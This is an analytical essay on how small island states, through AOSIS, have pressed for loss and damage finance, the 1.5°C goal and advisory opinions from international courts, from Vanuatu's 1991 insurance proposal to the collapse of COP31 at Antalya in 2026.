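Vanuatu first made the claim on the alliance's behalf, while governments were negotiating the climate convention. It proposed that industrialised countries finance an insurance pool for small islands and low-lying coastal developing countries. AOSIS's *An Insurance mechanism for the consequences of sea level rise* (1991) took its formula from a 1963 treaty on nuclear accidents, under which governments share the cost partly by national income and partly by the capacity of their reactors. Vanuatu replaced reactors with emissions:

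Country's share of the bill = ½ × (its GNP ÷ the group's GNP) + ½ × (its CO₂ ÷ the group's CO₂)

A country with 30% of the industrialised countries' combined gross national product (GNP) and 40% of their carbon dioxide emissions would pay 35% of the total. It could reduce its share by cutting emissions faster than the others, which AOSIS presented as one of the scheme's attractions. The total would be a percentage of the group's GNP, and the proposal left governments to agree on that percentage.

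No country would pay for the first ten years after the convention took effect. After that, contributions would fall due only if the sea had been rising at an agreed rate. If it had not, governments would check again every five years. A country that doubted the science therefore risked little by joining, since it would never owe anything if its doubts proved right. The delay also suited the islands, provided the money came in early enough to grow. At 5% interest above inflation, each $1 billion in the pool would become $4.3 billion in thirty years and $7 billion in forty.

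An island could claim only after the global sea level had passed agreed thresholds for height and rate of rise, the sea around the insured area had passed its own threshold, and another year had gone by. Its government would already have registered and valued what the island stood to lose. The value of assets that people buy and sell would be based on local economic output, and separate formulas would cover the rest. AOSIS argued that ordinary insurance valuations would miss most of the loss when an island with a tiny economy was submerged, because the inhabitants would lose their homeland and perhaps the income from 200 miles of surrounding sea. If the pool ran short, the claimants would share the money available.

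The minimum cover left out hurricanes and coral bleaching, since nobody could yet prove that warming had caused a particular storm. It also excluded anything a commercial insurer already covered. The pool's managers could consider whether an island could have prevented the loss, but they also had to consider whether it had ever had the money to do so.

The proposal stayed in the draft convention until the last negotiating session, in New York in May 1992, when negotiators removed every substantive annex. According to United Nations University's *The insurance scheme proposed by AOSIS*, an account by a supporter of the scheme, they said there was too little time to settle the details before the Rio summit, and some governments thought the convention shouldn't contain detailed mechanisms at all. Both reasons are believable, but the scheme would also have made rich countries pay in proportion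 to their emissions. That comes close to admitting fault, which those countries still refused to do long after the summit.

The convention still required its parties to consider insurance among other ways of helping vulnerable countries, and required developed countries to help these countries pay for adaptation. AOSIS planned to develop the outline into a full scheme and resubmit it. In a submission after the Marrakech conference of 2001, AOSIS noted that no insurance mechanism had followed.

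The islands had as much standing in 1991 as they have had since. But their demand was complicated and left the most important numbers blank, so a finance minister could not have known what he was being asked to sign.

### From Warsaw to Glasgow

The islands' next success came at Warsaw in November 2013, days after Typhoon Haiyan had killed thousands of people in the Philippines. Governments set up the Warsaw International Mechanism, a committee that gathers knowledge about loss and damage and coordinates the organisations working on it. The committee had no money to give out, but rich countries had still opposed it because they were wary of compensation claims.

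Floriánová chose these negotiations for her case study because they seemed the least likely place for weak states to succeed. She concluded that the islands had turned their vulnerability into "a moral asset", though one that works only on climate change. Her evidence includes interviews with Ian Fry of Tuvalu and a consultant to AOSIS, neither of whom was likely to understate the alliance's achievements.

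After Paris, the dispute moved to whether the Warsaw mechanism answered only to the parties to the Paris Agreement or also to the parties to the older convention, a procedural question with a great deal of money at stake. Paragraph 51 ruled out liability only under the Paris Agreement, and the convention contained nothing like it. The islands might therefore be able to get round the paragraph, but only if the mechanism also answered to the convention's parties. Gurresø, in *Understanding the Power Resources of Small Island States*, reports that the conferences of 2019 and 2021 both ended without settling the question.

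At Glasgow in 2021, developing countries jointly asked for a facility to finance loss and damage. The United States and the European Union refused, and the conference agreed to hold a dialogue on funding instead. Scotland, which is not a party to the convention, made the only notable offer when it pledged £2 million.

Six months before COP27, Gurresø, who had observed the talks for years, suggested that the islands lacked an authoritative estimate of how much money loss and damage required and how much was available. Nobody had published one, so donors could point to what they already gave to other climate funds. She recommended an annual report on the gap, and closer work between the islands and campaigners in rich countries, who could influence a government before it fixed its delegates' instructions. The islands got their fund before anyone had produced such a report.

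### Who gave way in 2022

In the summer of 2022, floods in Pakistan killed more than 1,700 people and caused about $30 billion in damage and losses. Pakistan chaired the Group of 77 and China that year, so the claim for loss and damage funding at COP27 in Egypt came from a bloc of more than 130 countries, led by one that had just suffered a disaster on a scale no small island could match. Before the conference opened, the bloc had insisted that this funding be on the formal agenda, and it was included for the first time. Rich countries accepted it on the understanding that the talks would not involve liability or compensation.

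The European Union gave way first. Frans Timmermans, who led its delegation, had argued that a new fund would take years to set up and that existing institutions could deliver money sooner. On the night of 17 November, with about a day of scheduled talks left, he offered to accept a fund if it served the most vulnerable countries and drew on a wider group of donors, by which he mainly meant China. He also wanted stronger commitments to cut emissions. The United States was then almost alone in opposing the fund, and dropped its objection two days later. Governments adopted the decision early on 20 November.

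The 2022 fund was the closest the islands had come to making powerful governments give up something they valued. The United States and the European Union had refused a fund for years, most recently only twelve months earlier. The Europeans had asked for stronger emissions cuts in return, but the final text did little to provide them, and Timmermans complained about it from the floor.

It is less clear that the islands' moral authority led to the fund. They first proposed payment for damage in 1991 and kept raising it for three decades, and without them it might never have reached the agenda. But the pressure in 2022 came from the whole developing world, and delegates had Pakistan's floods in mind. The European offer was also partly tactical, because a fund limited to the most vulnerable might have separated the islands and the poorest countries from China, though the bloc stayed together.

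Rich countries also gave up less than it appeared. They had most feared liability and compulsory payments, and the fund involves neither. Because contributions are voluntary, donors can keep the fund small.

### What the fund has paid

*Climate Funds Pledge Tracker* (Thwaites, 2026) records that governments formally established the fund on the first day of COP28, in Dubai in November 2023, and that several made pledges at once. The World Bank hosts the fund's secretariat. The Conversation criticised this arrangement for giving donors too much influence, although members from developing countries dominate the board.

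The United States offered $17.5 million to the fund. According to *Tracking Loss and Damage Fund*, a working document campaigners kept at the conference, John Kerry called it a commitment to the "Climate Impacts and Response Fund", a name that avoids the words loss and damage. The offer was about 2% of what all donors have since pledged. Under Vanuatu's 1991 formula, the United States would have owed roughly a third of the pool. The country withdrew from the fund's board in 2025.

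| | Amount | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Pledged by 27 contributors | $822 million | May 2026 |
| Covered by signed agreements | $592 million | May 2026 |
| Paid in | $456 million | May 2026 |
| Requested by 119 countries | $2.8 billion | June 2026 |
| Paid out | Nothing | November 2026 |
| Estimated need, economic damage only | $395 billion | For the year 2025 |

The first three figures come from Loss and Damage Collaboration's *From plans to action* (2026), which adds that some of the promised money is not due until 2028. The Indian Express' *Nepal becomes first beneficiary of global funding for loss & damage* reported the requests. Developing countries' board members used the estimate of need in July 2025, according to Scoop's *Developing Countries Decry "Problematic" Loss And Damage Finance Gap*. These members had an interest in a high estimate, and any such estimate depends on which losses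 one attributes to climate change. Even if the true figure were a tenth as large, everything pledged since 2023 would cover about 2% of one year's damage.

Part of the delay is normal for a new institution. The board had to hire staff, write rules and invite applications, and it chose to begin with a start-up phase. Eco-Business' *Concerns emerge over scaled down loss and damage fund* reported that members from rich countries moved to cut the sum for this phase from about $300 million to $250 million. The board received 176 requests for $5 million to $20 million each. By its July 2026 meeting, only projects in Jamaica, Haiti, Ivory Coast and Nigeria were ready for approval, and the board postponed the first awards, worth $92 million in total, until December (AFP's *After Nepal floods, loss and damage fund seeks way forward* (2026)). Jamaica and Haiti belong to AOSIS.

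The larger problem is that the fund may run out soon after it starts. Palmuu (2026), in *Loss & Damage Fund*, cites a World Bank figure of $474 million available in July 2026, about a sixth of what countries had already requested. The first formal round of new contributions will begin in 2027 at the earliest. Schalatek (2026), in *Fund for Responding to Loss and Damage*, warns that the start-up phase could use up most of the money and leave "a largely empty shell" while donors are cutting aid of every kind.

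The fund was not ready when Nepal asked it for emergency help in 2026. On 26 August an avalanche of ice and rock had caused floods that killed more than 1,400 people and left over 5,000 missing. Other developing countries supported Nepal's request, and in October the board held its first extraordinary meeting and set aside $20 million, the most that any single request can receive. Camila Minerva Rodriguez Tavarez, the board's co-chair from the Dominican Republic, told AFP, "We are not an emergency response fund." The $20 million was less than 0.5% of the government's estimate of the cost of rebuilding, and Nepal still had to submit a proposal before it could have the money (CNA's *UN climate disaster fund moves to provide US$20 million in aid*).

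The board had nevertheless acted within two months of a disaster, and at COP31 in Antalya that November several developing countries tried to make that speed the rule. *Loss and damage negotiations expose continuing divide over finance* (Hong, 2026) reports that the first draft asked the board to give priority to rapid payments and to consider what kind of disaster should trigger them. The European Union objected that this was "micro-managing" the board. The adopted text only encourages the board to learn from experience, and it omits an earlier sentence on the importance of adequate resources.

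The Solomon Islands tried to shame richer countries at the same conference. It pledged $400,000 to the Green Climate Fund, a larger and older fund that mainly helps developing countries to cut emissions and adapt. Grist's *Nepal hoped for flood aid at COP31. It got nothing* described the pledge as a pointed gesture at richer countries, which offered almost no new disaster aid. The day after the conference, India promised Nepal $1.6 billion, nearly twice what the loss and damage fund had raised from all its donors. India has long refused to be classed as a donor of climate aid, but Nepal borders both India and China.

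### The turn to the courts

Because the fund depends on goodwill, the islands had a reason to ask whether payment was a legal duty. They had been slow to put their case in those terms. In 2014 the political scientist Linda Wallbott published an analysis of nearly 50 AOSIS submissions and statements in the climate talks. She had expected the group to connect climate change with human rights, which would seem to strengthen its moral and legal arguments, but it did not. AOSIS spoke instead of a common concern, the multilateral process and principles that governments had already accepted.

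Wallbott offered three possible reasons. First, for a claim of right to work, someone must have violated it, and she noted that nobody can show that one country's emissions alone caused a particular loss in another. Second, some members of the coalition may have preferred not to invite scrutiny of their own conduct. Third, negotiators who had spent years on the climate treaties would naturally argue in the language of those treaties.

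Some island states had already made their case in terms of law and rights. The Maldives persuaded the UN Human Rights Council to adopt a resolution on climate change in 2008. Palau and the Marshall Islands called in 2011 for an advisory opinion from the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, but never got the request to a vote.

The idea of seeking an opinion from the court returned in 2019 through a class exercise. Twenty-seven law students at the University of the South Pacific's campus in Vanuatu formed a group called Pacific Islands Students Fighting Climate Change and wrote to the region's governments, asking them to request one. Vanuatu took up the proposal and announced a campaign for it in 2021.

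The General Assembly can ask the court for an opinion by majority vote, with no veto, so the campaign didn't need the consent of any large emitter. Vanuatu still sought as many supporters as possible. It drafted the question with a group of 18 countries that included Germany, New Zealand and Bangladesh, and more than 130 countries eventually sponsored the resolution. The United States did not sponsor it and said it preferred diplomacy. The Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote on 29 March 2023.

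The resolution put two questions to the court. The first was what international law obliges states to do to protect the climate for present and future generations. The second was what legal consequences follow for states that have caused significant harm to it, particularly towards small islands and towards the peoples and individuals affected. The resolution cited the main human rights treaties alongside the climate ones, so the link between human rights and climate that Wallbott had looked for was now in the question itself. The change was partly in the venue and the messenger, since Vanuatu, rather than AOSIS, brought the request to New York.

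### A parallel opinion on the sea

A smaller group of islands had taken a quicker route. In October 2021 Antigua and Barbuda and Tuvalu, which together have fewer than 120,000 people, signed a treaty creating the Commission of Small Island States on Climate Change and International Law. They didn't need anyone else's vote to create it, and the treaty gave it the power to request opinions from the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, a court in Hamburg. The commission sent its request in December 2022.

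On 21 May 2024 the tribunal held unanimously that greenhouse gases from human activity are pollution of the marine environment under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, because the ocean absorbs carbon dioxide and most of the heat these gases trap. States must therefore take all necessary measures to prevent, reduce and control these emissions. Whether a state has complied depends on how hard it tried, and the tribunal called the standard of effort "stringent". Governments must take account of the best available science and the 1.5°C goal, and complying with the Paris Agreement alone may not be enough. The convention binds China and the European Union but not the United States, which never joined.

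### What the World Court held

The World Court heard 96 states in December 2024, more than in any earlier case. Several large emitters, including the United States and Saudi Arabia, argued that the climate treaties were the only law that applied. Those treaties let each government write its own national plan and do not provide for compensation, so accepting this argument would have defeated most of the islands' case.

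On 23 July 2025, the World Court unanimously rejected the argument that climate treaties alone set states' duties on climate change. It found that states also have duties under customary law, which binds every state whether or not it has signed a treaty. These include duties to prevent significant harm to the environment and to cooperate in doing so. A country that leaves the Paris Agreement, as the United States has, still has both duties.

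The court described 1.5°C as the parties' "agreed primary temperature goal". Article 2 doesn't settle this, so the judges relied on decisions from later conferences, including Glasgow and Dubai. Governments had treated those decisions as political statements, and many had probably agreed to them on that basis. The islands' long effort to get 1.5°C into every text turned out to have legal value.

The court also limited governments' freedom over their national plans. Each plan must represent the country's highest possible ambition, and the plans together must be capable of meeting the goal. The standard varies with a country's means and past emissions, so Britain and Chad do not owe the same effort. A government may also break the law by supporting fossil fuels, for example through subsidies or licences for new exploration. Human rights law applies as well, since people cannot enjoy rights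 such as life and health without a clean and healthy environment.

A state that breaks these duties must stop, and it may owe full reparation, which can mean restoring what was damaged or paying compensation. The injured country has to show a "sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between the unlawful conduct and its loss, which is the obstacle Wallbott had pointed out. The judges accepted that this link is harder to show for climate change than for local pollution, but said it was not impossible, and they noted that scientists can estimate each country's share of past and present emissions. They did not find that any particular state had broken the law, and they did not put a price on any loss.

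The World Court also answered a question that Simon Kofe had raised for Tuvalu, saying that a state does not necessarily cease to exist when its territory goes under water.

Vanuatu took the opinion back to the General Assembly in 2026 with a draft resolution that called on governments to act on it and proposed a register where countries could record climate damage. The United States urged other governments to press Vanuatu to withdraw the draft. General Assembly resolutions on such matters are recommendations, so the opinion would remain advisory even if every government supported the resolution. The political text negotiators drafted at Antalya that November did not mention the opinion.

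### Law compared with moral appeal

The courts gave the islands things that thirty years of negotiation had not. In the climate talks, the islands need the agreement of states that would bear the cost. At the World Court, they had to persuade fifteen judges instead, whose view carries weight because they owed the islands nothing. No government could water down the court's opinion by objecting to a paragraph.

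Moral authority helped the islands get their question to the court. States that disliked the question could have demanded a vote in 2023, but evidently preferred not to be seen opposing Pacific students and a country that two cyclones had struck that month. Letting the question through carried little risk, though, because a government could still argue against the islands in court, as several later did.

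An opinion may also change later bargaining. A delegate who once had to argue that her country deserved help can now say it may be owed compensation, which is more awkward to refuse. This is a stronger form of rhetorical entrapment, but it has the same weakness, because it works only on governments that care whether others think they obey the law.

The World Court's opinion has not raised much money so far. Pledges to the loss and damage fund stood at $789 million shortly before the court gave its opinion and $822 million the following spring, an increase of about 4%. Donors may need more time to respond, and some may be more reluctant to pay now, in case a payment looks like an admission of liability.

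To get a binding judgment, an island would have to sue a particular state, and the World Court can hear such a case only if that state consents. The United States, China and Russia do not accept the court's general jurisdiction, while Germany and Japan accept it with some exceptions. Britain also accepts it but excludes disputes with present or former Commonwealth members, which rules out suits by most members of AOSIS, including Vanuatu.

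## How often the islands lose, and the collapse at Antalya in 2026

Few islands can take a large emitter to court, so they still depend mainly on the yearly climate talks. Their best-known campaigns there, for 1.5°C and for the loss and damage fund, at least partly succeeded, so anyone who looks only at these will overrate the alliance. Some researchers have tried to correct for this by counting results across many countries and issues.

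### Counting wins and losses

Weiler (2012), in *Determinants of bargaining success in the climate change negotiations*, drew on interviews with delegates from 56 countries in 2009 and 2010. The delegates placed their governments on a scale for each of eight issues. On paying for adaptation, for example, 0 meant voluntary private money and 100 meant compulsory payments of about $100 billion a year by industrialised countries. Weiler then placed the Cancún agreements of December 2010 on the same scales and scored each country:

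Success = 100 × (1 − distance between the country's position and the outcome ÷ greatest possible distance)

If a country asked for 100 and the outcome was 75, it ended up 25 points away out of a possible 75, and scored 67. Weiler weighted the overall score toward the issues a country had raised most often in the talks.

He found that, with wealth, emissions and other factors held constant, the most vulnerable country in the sample could expect to score about 16 points more than the least vulnerable. The largest economy had a bigger advantage over the smallest, of more than 30 points. Delegation size made no difference once he accounted for wealth.

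The index behind the 16 points covers many kinds of environmental vulnerability, so they can't be read as a measure of moral authority. Germany scores 4.15, above the average of 3.36 in a sample that runs from 1.67 to 4.9, though its influence does not come from any risk that it will disappear.

The seven AOSIS members in the sample scored about 29 on average, against 47 for all participants. Only Papua New Guinea, the member that had broken with the alliance at Copenhagen, beat the overall average, with 50. The Maldives scored 41, Kiribati 27 and Comoros 0. Vulnerability may have helped these countries, but not enough to make up for being small and poor.

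Weiler says his strongest finding is probably that extreme positions lowered a country's score, by between 0.6 and 1 point for each point of distance from the average position. This is weaker evidence against a campaign like the one for 1.5°C than it appears, because the effect is partly arithmetic. Compromises tend to fall near the middle, so a country that starts far from the middle will usually end up far from the compromise, even if it has pulled the compromise towards itself.

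The score also measures agreement with a text rather than influence over it, and Weiler concedes that luck may play a part. The United States scored only 15, partly because it preferred voluntary finance and the Cancún agreements contained a collective promise of $100 billion a year. But the agreements gave no country a specific share, so the United States could still decide how much to pay despite its low score.

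*Post Paris agreement negotiations* (2024) used a simpler method, checking whether each of developing countries' main requests between 2017 and 2023 had reached a conference decision. It found progress on 29 issues, including loss and damage and faster finance for small islands, and another 18 that governments had acknowledged but not fully addressed. That is a respectable record, but the count gives a decision on procedure the same weight as one on fossil fuels, and a request can reach a decision that nobody acts on.

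Neither count explains why a strong state would give way, which Genovese's book tries to do. She argues that weak countries' moral authority comes from strong states, and rejects the idea that weak countries gain power simply by caring about the climate more than others and coordinating their demands. To test her theory, she compared countries' position papers with the texts that conferences adopted, and added measures of climate risk and statements that the press and campaigners issued during the talks. She reports that the evidence supports it.

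Such records can show that rich countries talked about vulnerability and that the outcome moved the same way. They are weaker evidence of motive, because a government that concedes for other reasons will still prefer to say it acted out of concern for the vulnerable. If Genovese is right, though, the islands should do worse when voters in rich countries lose interest in global justice, whatever the islands do.

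### Whether the alliance has held together

The alliance may also have lost because its members stopped working together. Betzold and colleagues found that members shifted from joint to separate proposals, especially on cutting emissions, where the group's share of the references fell from 72% in 2001–2005 to 19% in 2006–2011. On adaptation, its share fell from 64% to 43%.

However, most members that wrote separately about emissions repeated the common position. AOSIS wanted developed countries to cut emissions by at least 40% by 2020, and the Maldives asked for 45%. Members did disagree about forests. Papua New Guinea and Costa Rica had proposed in 2005 that countries get credit for slowing deforestation, and several AOSIS members wanted to sell such credits on carbon markets. Tuvalu opposed this, and AOSIS never submitted a joint position on it.

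Members may submit separate proposals because they disagree or because they have divided the work, and the number of proposals alone doesn't show which. A Samoan negotiator described a division of labour when he said that his country gave Tuvalu space because "people will listen more to Tuvalu than to us". His account treats moral authority as something the alliance can manage by sending forward whichever member has the most to lose. The study measured how far members agreed with one another, not what they obtained, so it offers little evidence on whether unity produces results.

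### From Glasgow to Belém

The islands' record at recent conferences has been mixed at best, even when they were united. At Glasgow in 2021 they disliked the late switch to a "phase down" of coal, but accepted it because they needed other parts of the agreement.

At COP28 in Dubai two years later, the island states wanted governments to commit to phasing out all fossil fuels. Cedric Schuster of Samoa, then chair of AOSIS, said, "We will not sign our death certificate." The final text instead called on countries to "transition away" from fossil fuels. Fossil fuel producers approved of that wording, according to The Conversation. The conference president declared the text adopted while the island delegations were out of the room, so they could not use their right to object. Afterwards, AOSIS complained of a "litany of loopholes", and its lead negotiator, Anne Rasmussen, told the hall she was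 confused about what had happened. Delegates gave her a standing ovation, but the decision stood.

At COP29 in Baku in 2024, AOSIS and the least developed countries walked out of a meeting on a new goal for climate finance, saying nobody was listening to them. They returned, and the conference set the goal at $300 billion a year by 2035, without the guaranteed share both groups had asked for.

Before COP30 in Belém, Brazil, AOSIS proposed an agenda item on its main concern, the gap between countries' plans and the 1.5°C limit. Only 64 countries, with 30% of world emissions, had submitted new plans, according to SKN Pulse's *Our world's 1.5°C turning point is here* (2025). Ilana Seid, the chair of AOSIS, called the world's course unacceptable "morally, scientifically, and legally". The Brazilian hosts handled the proposal in separate consultations, along with other disputed items, and it did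 not become a formal item of its own. The main political text from Belém did not name fossil fuels, but the islands and the European Union let it pass.

### What the islands wanted at Antalya

COP31 opened in Antalya in November 2026 with the islands unusually prominent. Turkey was the host, but Australia ran the negotiations, and Fiji had held a preparatory meeting in October. Tonga's prime minister, Fatafehi Fakafānua, said it had taken until COP31 for the islands to be "really center stage". The New Indian Express reported that the islands hoped to leave with $500 million for climate resilience and $200 million for disaster warning systems. The United States was absent for the second year running, and a war between the United States and Iran had pushed up energy prices.

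The presidencies wanted a cover decision, which they called the Antalya Pact. An early draft called for a faster phase-out of fossil fuels. The presidencies took this out after Saudi Arabia, India and China objected, according to Daily Maverick's *Longest-ever UN climate talks collapse over fossil fuels and funding* (2026). More than 130 countries wanted the pact to at least repeat the Dubai wording. The final version only recalled the Dubai outcome "in its entirety", without mentioning that it concerned coal, oil and gas.

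The islands were therefore defending a sentence they had attacked as inadequate three years earlier. In their closing statement, reported by ABC Color, they listed six demands that they thought the draft did not meet clearly enough.

| What AOSIS demanded | What the final draft offered |
|---|---|
| The transition away from fossil fuels agreed in Dubai, with faster methane cuts | A reference to the Dubai outcome that did not name fossil fuels |
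| A clear process for tripling adaptation finance by 2035 | The goal of tripling, with options for a starting figure to follow within a year |
| Recognition of the IPCC as the best available science, and a date for its next assessment | A line on the importance of its reports for the 2028 review of progress |
| A guarantee that new electricity would come from clean sources | A goal of 35% of final energy use from electricity by 2035, with no requirement that it be clean |
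| Equal treatment for work on oceans and on mountains | Calls for ocean action, but not clear parity |
| Recognition of the World Court's opinion | No mention |

The demand for a date mattered because Saudi Arabia, India and Kenya had tried to delay the next IPCC reports, and the islands wanted the reports finished before governments reviewed their progress in 2028. As at Katowice, some governments that disliked the probable findings had an interest in keeping them out of the negotiations.

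All six demands were reasonable, but in 2009 the islands' case had been simple enough to fit on a badge. By 2026 they had won so many provisions in UN texts on oceans, finance, science and law that a single conference could disappoint them in half a dozen ways.

### The final weekend

The conference was due to end on Friday 20 November. On Saturday some delegations threatened to walk out, and the presidencies hurriedly brought the European Union and Saudi Arabia together to look for a compromise, but they didn't find one. Murat Kurum, the Turkish environment minister and conference president, put the pact to the closing session on Sunday afternoon, 44 hours late.

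Darragh O'Brien of Ireland, speaking for the European Union, said it would not endorse a pact that "does not even mention fossil fuels". Kathy Jetñil-Kijiner, who had read her poem to world leaders in 2014 and was now the Marshall Islands' climate envoy, told delegates, "We will not accept an outcome that undermines our security and threatens our future." Vanuatu and Belize also rejected the text, according to Prothom Alo's *COP31 fails to agree climate deal in chaotic finale*. Britain's negotiator, Kate Hughes, called the text "a lowest common denominator".

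Panama's chief negotiator, Ana Aguilar, said the text repeated old promises, weakened some earlier language and relied too much on carbon capture, which traps carbon dioxide from power stations and factories. The draft proposed expanding it to the scale of billions of tonnes by 2035. Saudi Arabia's negotiator defended the technology on behalf of the Arab Group, saying that countries should be free to choose their own solutions.

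India, speaking for the Like-Minded Developing Countries bloc, also had reservations but was prepared to accept the text. The draft acknowledged that past emissions had used up at least four-fifths of the carbon budget for 1.5°C, and India's main complaint was that it did not identify whose emissions they were. The islands had been making much the same point about historical responsibility since 1991, but at Antalya they and India were on opposite sides of the decision.

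Kurum said there was plainly no consensus and that "these decisions have not been adopted". Hindustan Times reports that no conference had failed to adopt its cover decision since Copenhagen in 2009.

### Whose refusal mattered

Under consensus, any one of the objections might have been enough to block agreement. *COP 31 was a flop* (Global Voices, 2026) reports that nearly 40 countries objected, including Norway and Canada, both large oil exporters. If that figure counts the European Union's 27 members individually, they, Britain, Norway and Canada made up about three-quarters of the objectors.

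A few islands could perhaps have stopped the pact without the Europeans. Half a dozen small and middle-sized countries kept the Copenhagen conference from adopting its accord in 2009, although the chair at Cancún overruled Bolivia when it objected alone. It is less likely that the islands would have kept objecting if the Europeans had accepted the text. Most of them gave way at Copenhagen once the rich countries had agreed, and they later let weaker language through at Glasgow and Belém. AOSIS said only that "many" of its members could not support the pact.

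The best clue is that when the presidencies needed a compromise on the Saturday, they called in the European Union and Saudi Arabia, evidently thinking those two could settle the matter. No participant has published an account that answers the question, but the European refusal was probably decisive.

That does not settle why the Europeans refused. Genovese would expect the islands' vulnerability to make accepting the text embarrassing for European governments at home, and their ministers did face campaigners urging countries to reject it. But the European Union also had its own reasons to want a move away from oil and gas, since it imports most of both and they had just become more expensive. It was also under attack over climate finance. Its climate commissioner, Wopke Hoekstra, had reportedly called new climate finance "dead in the water" before negotiations began. Siding with the islands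 on fossil fuels cost the Europeans much less than siding with them on finance would have. Jetñil-Kijiner complained about this in Antalya, saying that "our partners showed up to this COP with empty hands".

### What fell with the pact

The islands lost some things they wanted. The pact would have called for action on oceans, forests and methane, and recorded governments' agreement that they must limit how far and for how long warming exceeds 1.5°C. Mail & Guardian's *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen* explains that none of this now has any standing. Governments also failed to extend a separate programme on cutting emissions.

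The islands lost less on adaptation finance than it might seem. Governments had already agreed at Belém to aim to triple it by 2035, and that commitment survives, but they haven't agreed on the sum to be tripled. Tripling the $40 billion a year promised at Glasgow would give $120 billion, the figure African negotiators wanted, according to allAfrica's *COP31 Ends in Deadlock, Leaving Ethiopia to Pick Up the Pieces*. The presidencies had dropped that figure before the final session, so the islands gave up a promise to discuss which sum to triple, with no new money attached.

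Rejecting the pact also kept the Dubai decision as governments' latest joint statement on fossil fuels, instead of replacing it with a vaguer one. Governments also adopted several narrower decisions, including one to set up a task force on measuring progress in adaptation. Refusal was therefore a defensible choice for the islands, but not much of a victory. Because decisions required consensus, the islands could help block a text they disliked, but Saudi Arabia could also keep out the sentence they wanted, and an oil exporter can live with that stalemate for much longer than an atoll can.

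AOSIS seems to have seen the danger. It had helped to defeat a draft that contained much of what it wanted, and in the same closing statement it asked governments to save the useful parts by the end of 2027. It named the tripling of adaptation finance, easier access to climate funds and the work on oceans.

### A survival threshold that the world will probably cross

By then little of the carbon budget was left, and UN officials were saying that the world would probably miss the 1.5°C target at the centre of the islands' case. In September 2026 the UN Environment Programme published a report on overshoot, the period in which warming exceeds 1.5°C before coming back down, if policy allows.

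AOSIS evidently feared that governments would treat this as permission to give up. In its reply of 2 September, *Countries Cannot Walk Away From 1.5C* (2026), the alliance insisted that the limit was "not an arbitrary goal" and that the report was not a verdict on it. It said governments should keep the overshoot small and short, and bring warming back below 1.5°C as quickly as possible. Later in the statement it spoke of stabilising the climate "as close to 1.5°C as possible", a slightly different and perhaps more realistic aim.

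Adelle Thomas, a Bahamian scientist and a vice-chair of one of the IPCC's working groups, said at Antalya that 1.5°C is "not a temperature threshold for us, it's a survival threshold". Taken literally, this argument becomes awkward once warming passes 1.5°C. Either the islands are beyond saving, which leaves less reason to cut emissions for their sake, or they are still there, and a sceptic will ask what the threshold meant.

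Hardly anyone at AOSIS means it so literally. The alliance also says that every fraction of a degree matters, which implies that harm grows steadily with warming and doesn't begin at a particular temperature. This is closer to the science and gives governments a reason to act at 1.6°C or 1.7°C. But it weakens the case for 1.5°C in particular, because if each tenth of a degree does similar damage, a negotiator can always propose a limit one tenth higher.

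1.5°C is better read as a level of risk, above which lasting losses become more likely. Some of those losses will remain even if temperatures fall again. A dead reef may not grow back, and the sea keeps rising for centuries after the air stops warming. On this view, a twenty-year overshoot is much worse for an atoll than the eventual return to 1.5°C would suggest, which is why AOSIS wants to limit how long an overshoot lasts as well as how far temperatures rise above 1.5°C.

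The 1.5°C limit can also serve as a standard of conduct. A speed limit still applies after drivers break it, and they may have to pay for the damage. The World Court's description of 1.5°C as the parties' primary goal strengthens this reading. Once warming has passed the limit, the islands will increasingly ask large emitters to reverse the harm and to pay, rather than to prevent it. Rich countries have resisted payment more stubbornly than anything else.

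Lowering temperatures again will almost certainly require removing very large amounts of carbon dioxide from the air. Oil exporters have an interest in blurring the difference between this and capturing carbon dioxide at a power station, and either can serve as an excuse to keep burning fossil fuels. The islands therefore have to argue for carbon removal later and against relying on it now, which is much harder to explain than a single number.

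### A less permissive world

The islands' difficulties may also have causes outside the climate talks. Bishop, Bouhia and colleagues (2025), in *Sustaining Development in Small Islands*, argue that small island states have done better under the post-war international order than people usually admit, because its norms protect countries that can't protect themselves. They name three such norms. Sovereign equality gives Tuvalu, with about 11,000 people, the same vote in the UN General Assembly as China. Non-interference means it doesn't need a powerful protector. The right to development supports its claim to aid. They call this order "permissive" because it leaves small states with choices they wouldn't have if every state had to fend for itself.

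Bishop and colleagues describe the 1990s as the islands' best decade. Decolonisation had given small island states about a fifth of the seats at the UN, and through AOSIS they got international organisations to recognise them as a special case. The international order then began to weaken. Bishop and colleagues point to the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the financial crisis of 2008, the rivalry between the United States and China, and the return of war to Europe. They advise island leaders to defend and improve the existing order, because the alternatives would probably be worse for the islands.

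If this is right, moral authority always depended in part on governments wanting to be seen keeping the rules. Shaming stops working when a large state no longer cares, or no longer attends. The United States wanted the islands' approval at Paris but had no use for it by 2026, and its absence from Antalya fits the argument well.

The dates fit the theory less well. In the 1990s, when the order was supposedly at its most permissive, the islands had little effect on the Kyoto emissions targets. The 1.5°C goal, the loss and damage fund and the World Court's opinion all came after 2008. One could answer that these were delayed results of the recognition won in the 1990s, but that makes the theory hard to test. Bishop and colleagues describe their arguments, which mainly concern development and aid, as "at times, polemical". Britain, one of the powers that built the order they defend, funded their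 research network.

### Coalitions outside the UN talks

Some islands have instead concluded from the same events that they should stop waiting for everyone to agree. In 2015, Pacific countries proposed a treaty to phase out fossil fuels. About 30 developing countries were working on one by COP31, where St Vincent and the Grenadines, Guatemala, Panama, Kenya and Ghana joined them. Kevin Hope, St Vincent's ambassador, said that governments had agreed on the transition but still lacked a framework to settle "who must act first, at what pace, and with what financial support".

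Supporters of the idea also met in Santa Marta, Colombia, at a conference convened by Colombia and the Netherlands. Participants included Jamaica, the Maldives and St Lucia. Saudi Arabia can't block a treaty it isn't negotiating, so the members can write down what they want without weakening it to suit their opponents. The campaigns against land mines and cluster munitions worked the same way.

Colombia's support gives the process more weight because the country has income to give up. Coal, oil and gas brought in about half of its export income when it endorsed the treaty in 2023. The largest producers and consumers are still not taking part, however, and if thirty countries leave their oil in the ground, others can sell more of theirs. A treaty among willing countries could organise money and expertise for those that want to give up fossil fuels, and might in time make fossil fuel production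 less respectable, but it would do little for the atolls unless much larger countries joined.

The islands are also not ready to leave the UN talks, where they have seats on committees and the attention of the press for two weeks a year. Fakafānua told reporters at Antalya that "we're better with COP than without". AOSIS ended its closing statement by promising to put all its strength behind the current and incoming presidencies. The next conference, COP32, will meet in Addis Ababa in 2027.

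## Barbados and other states as a moral voice on AI

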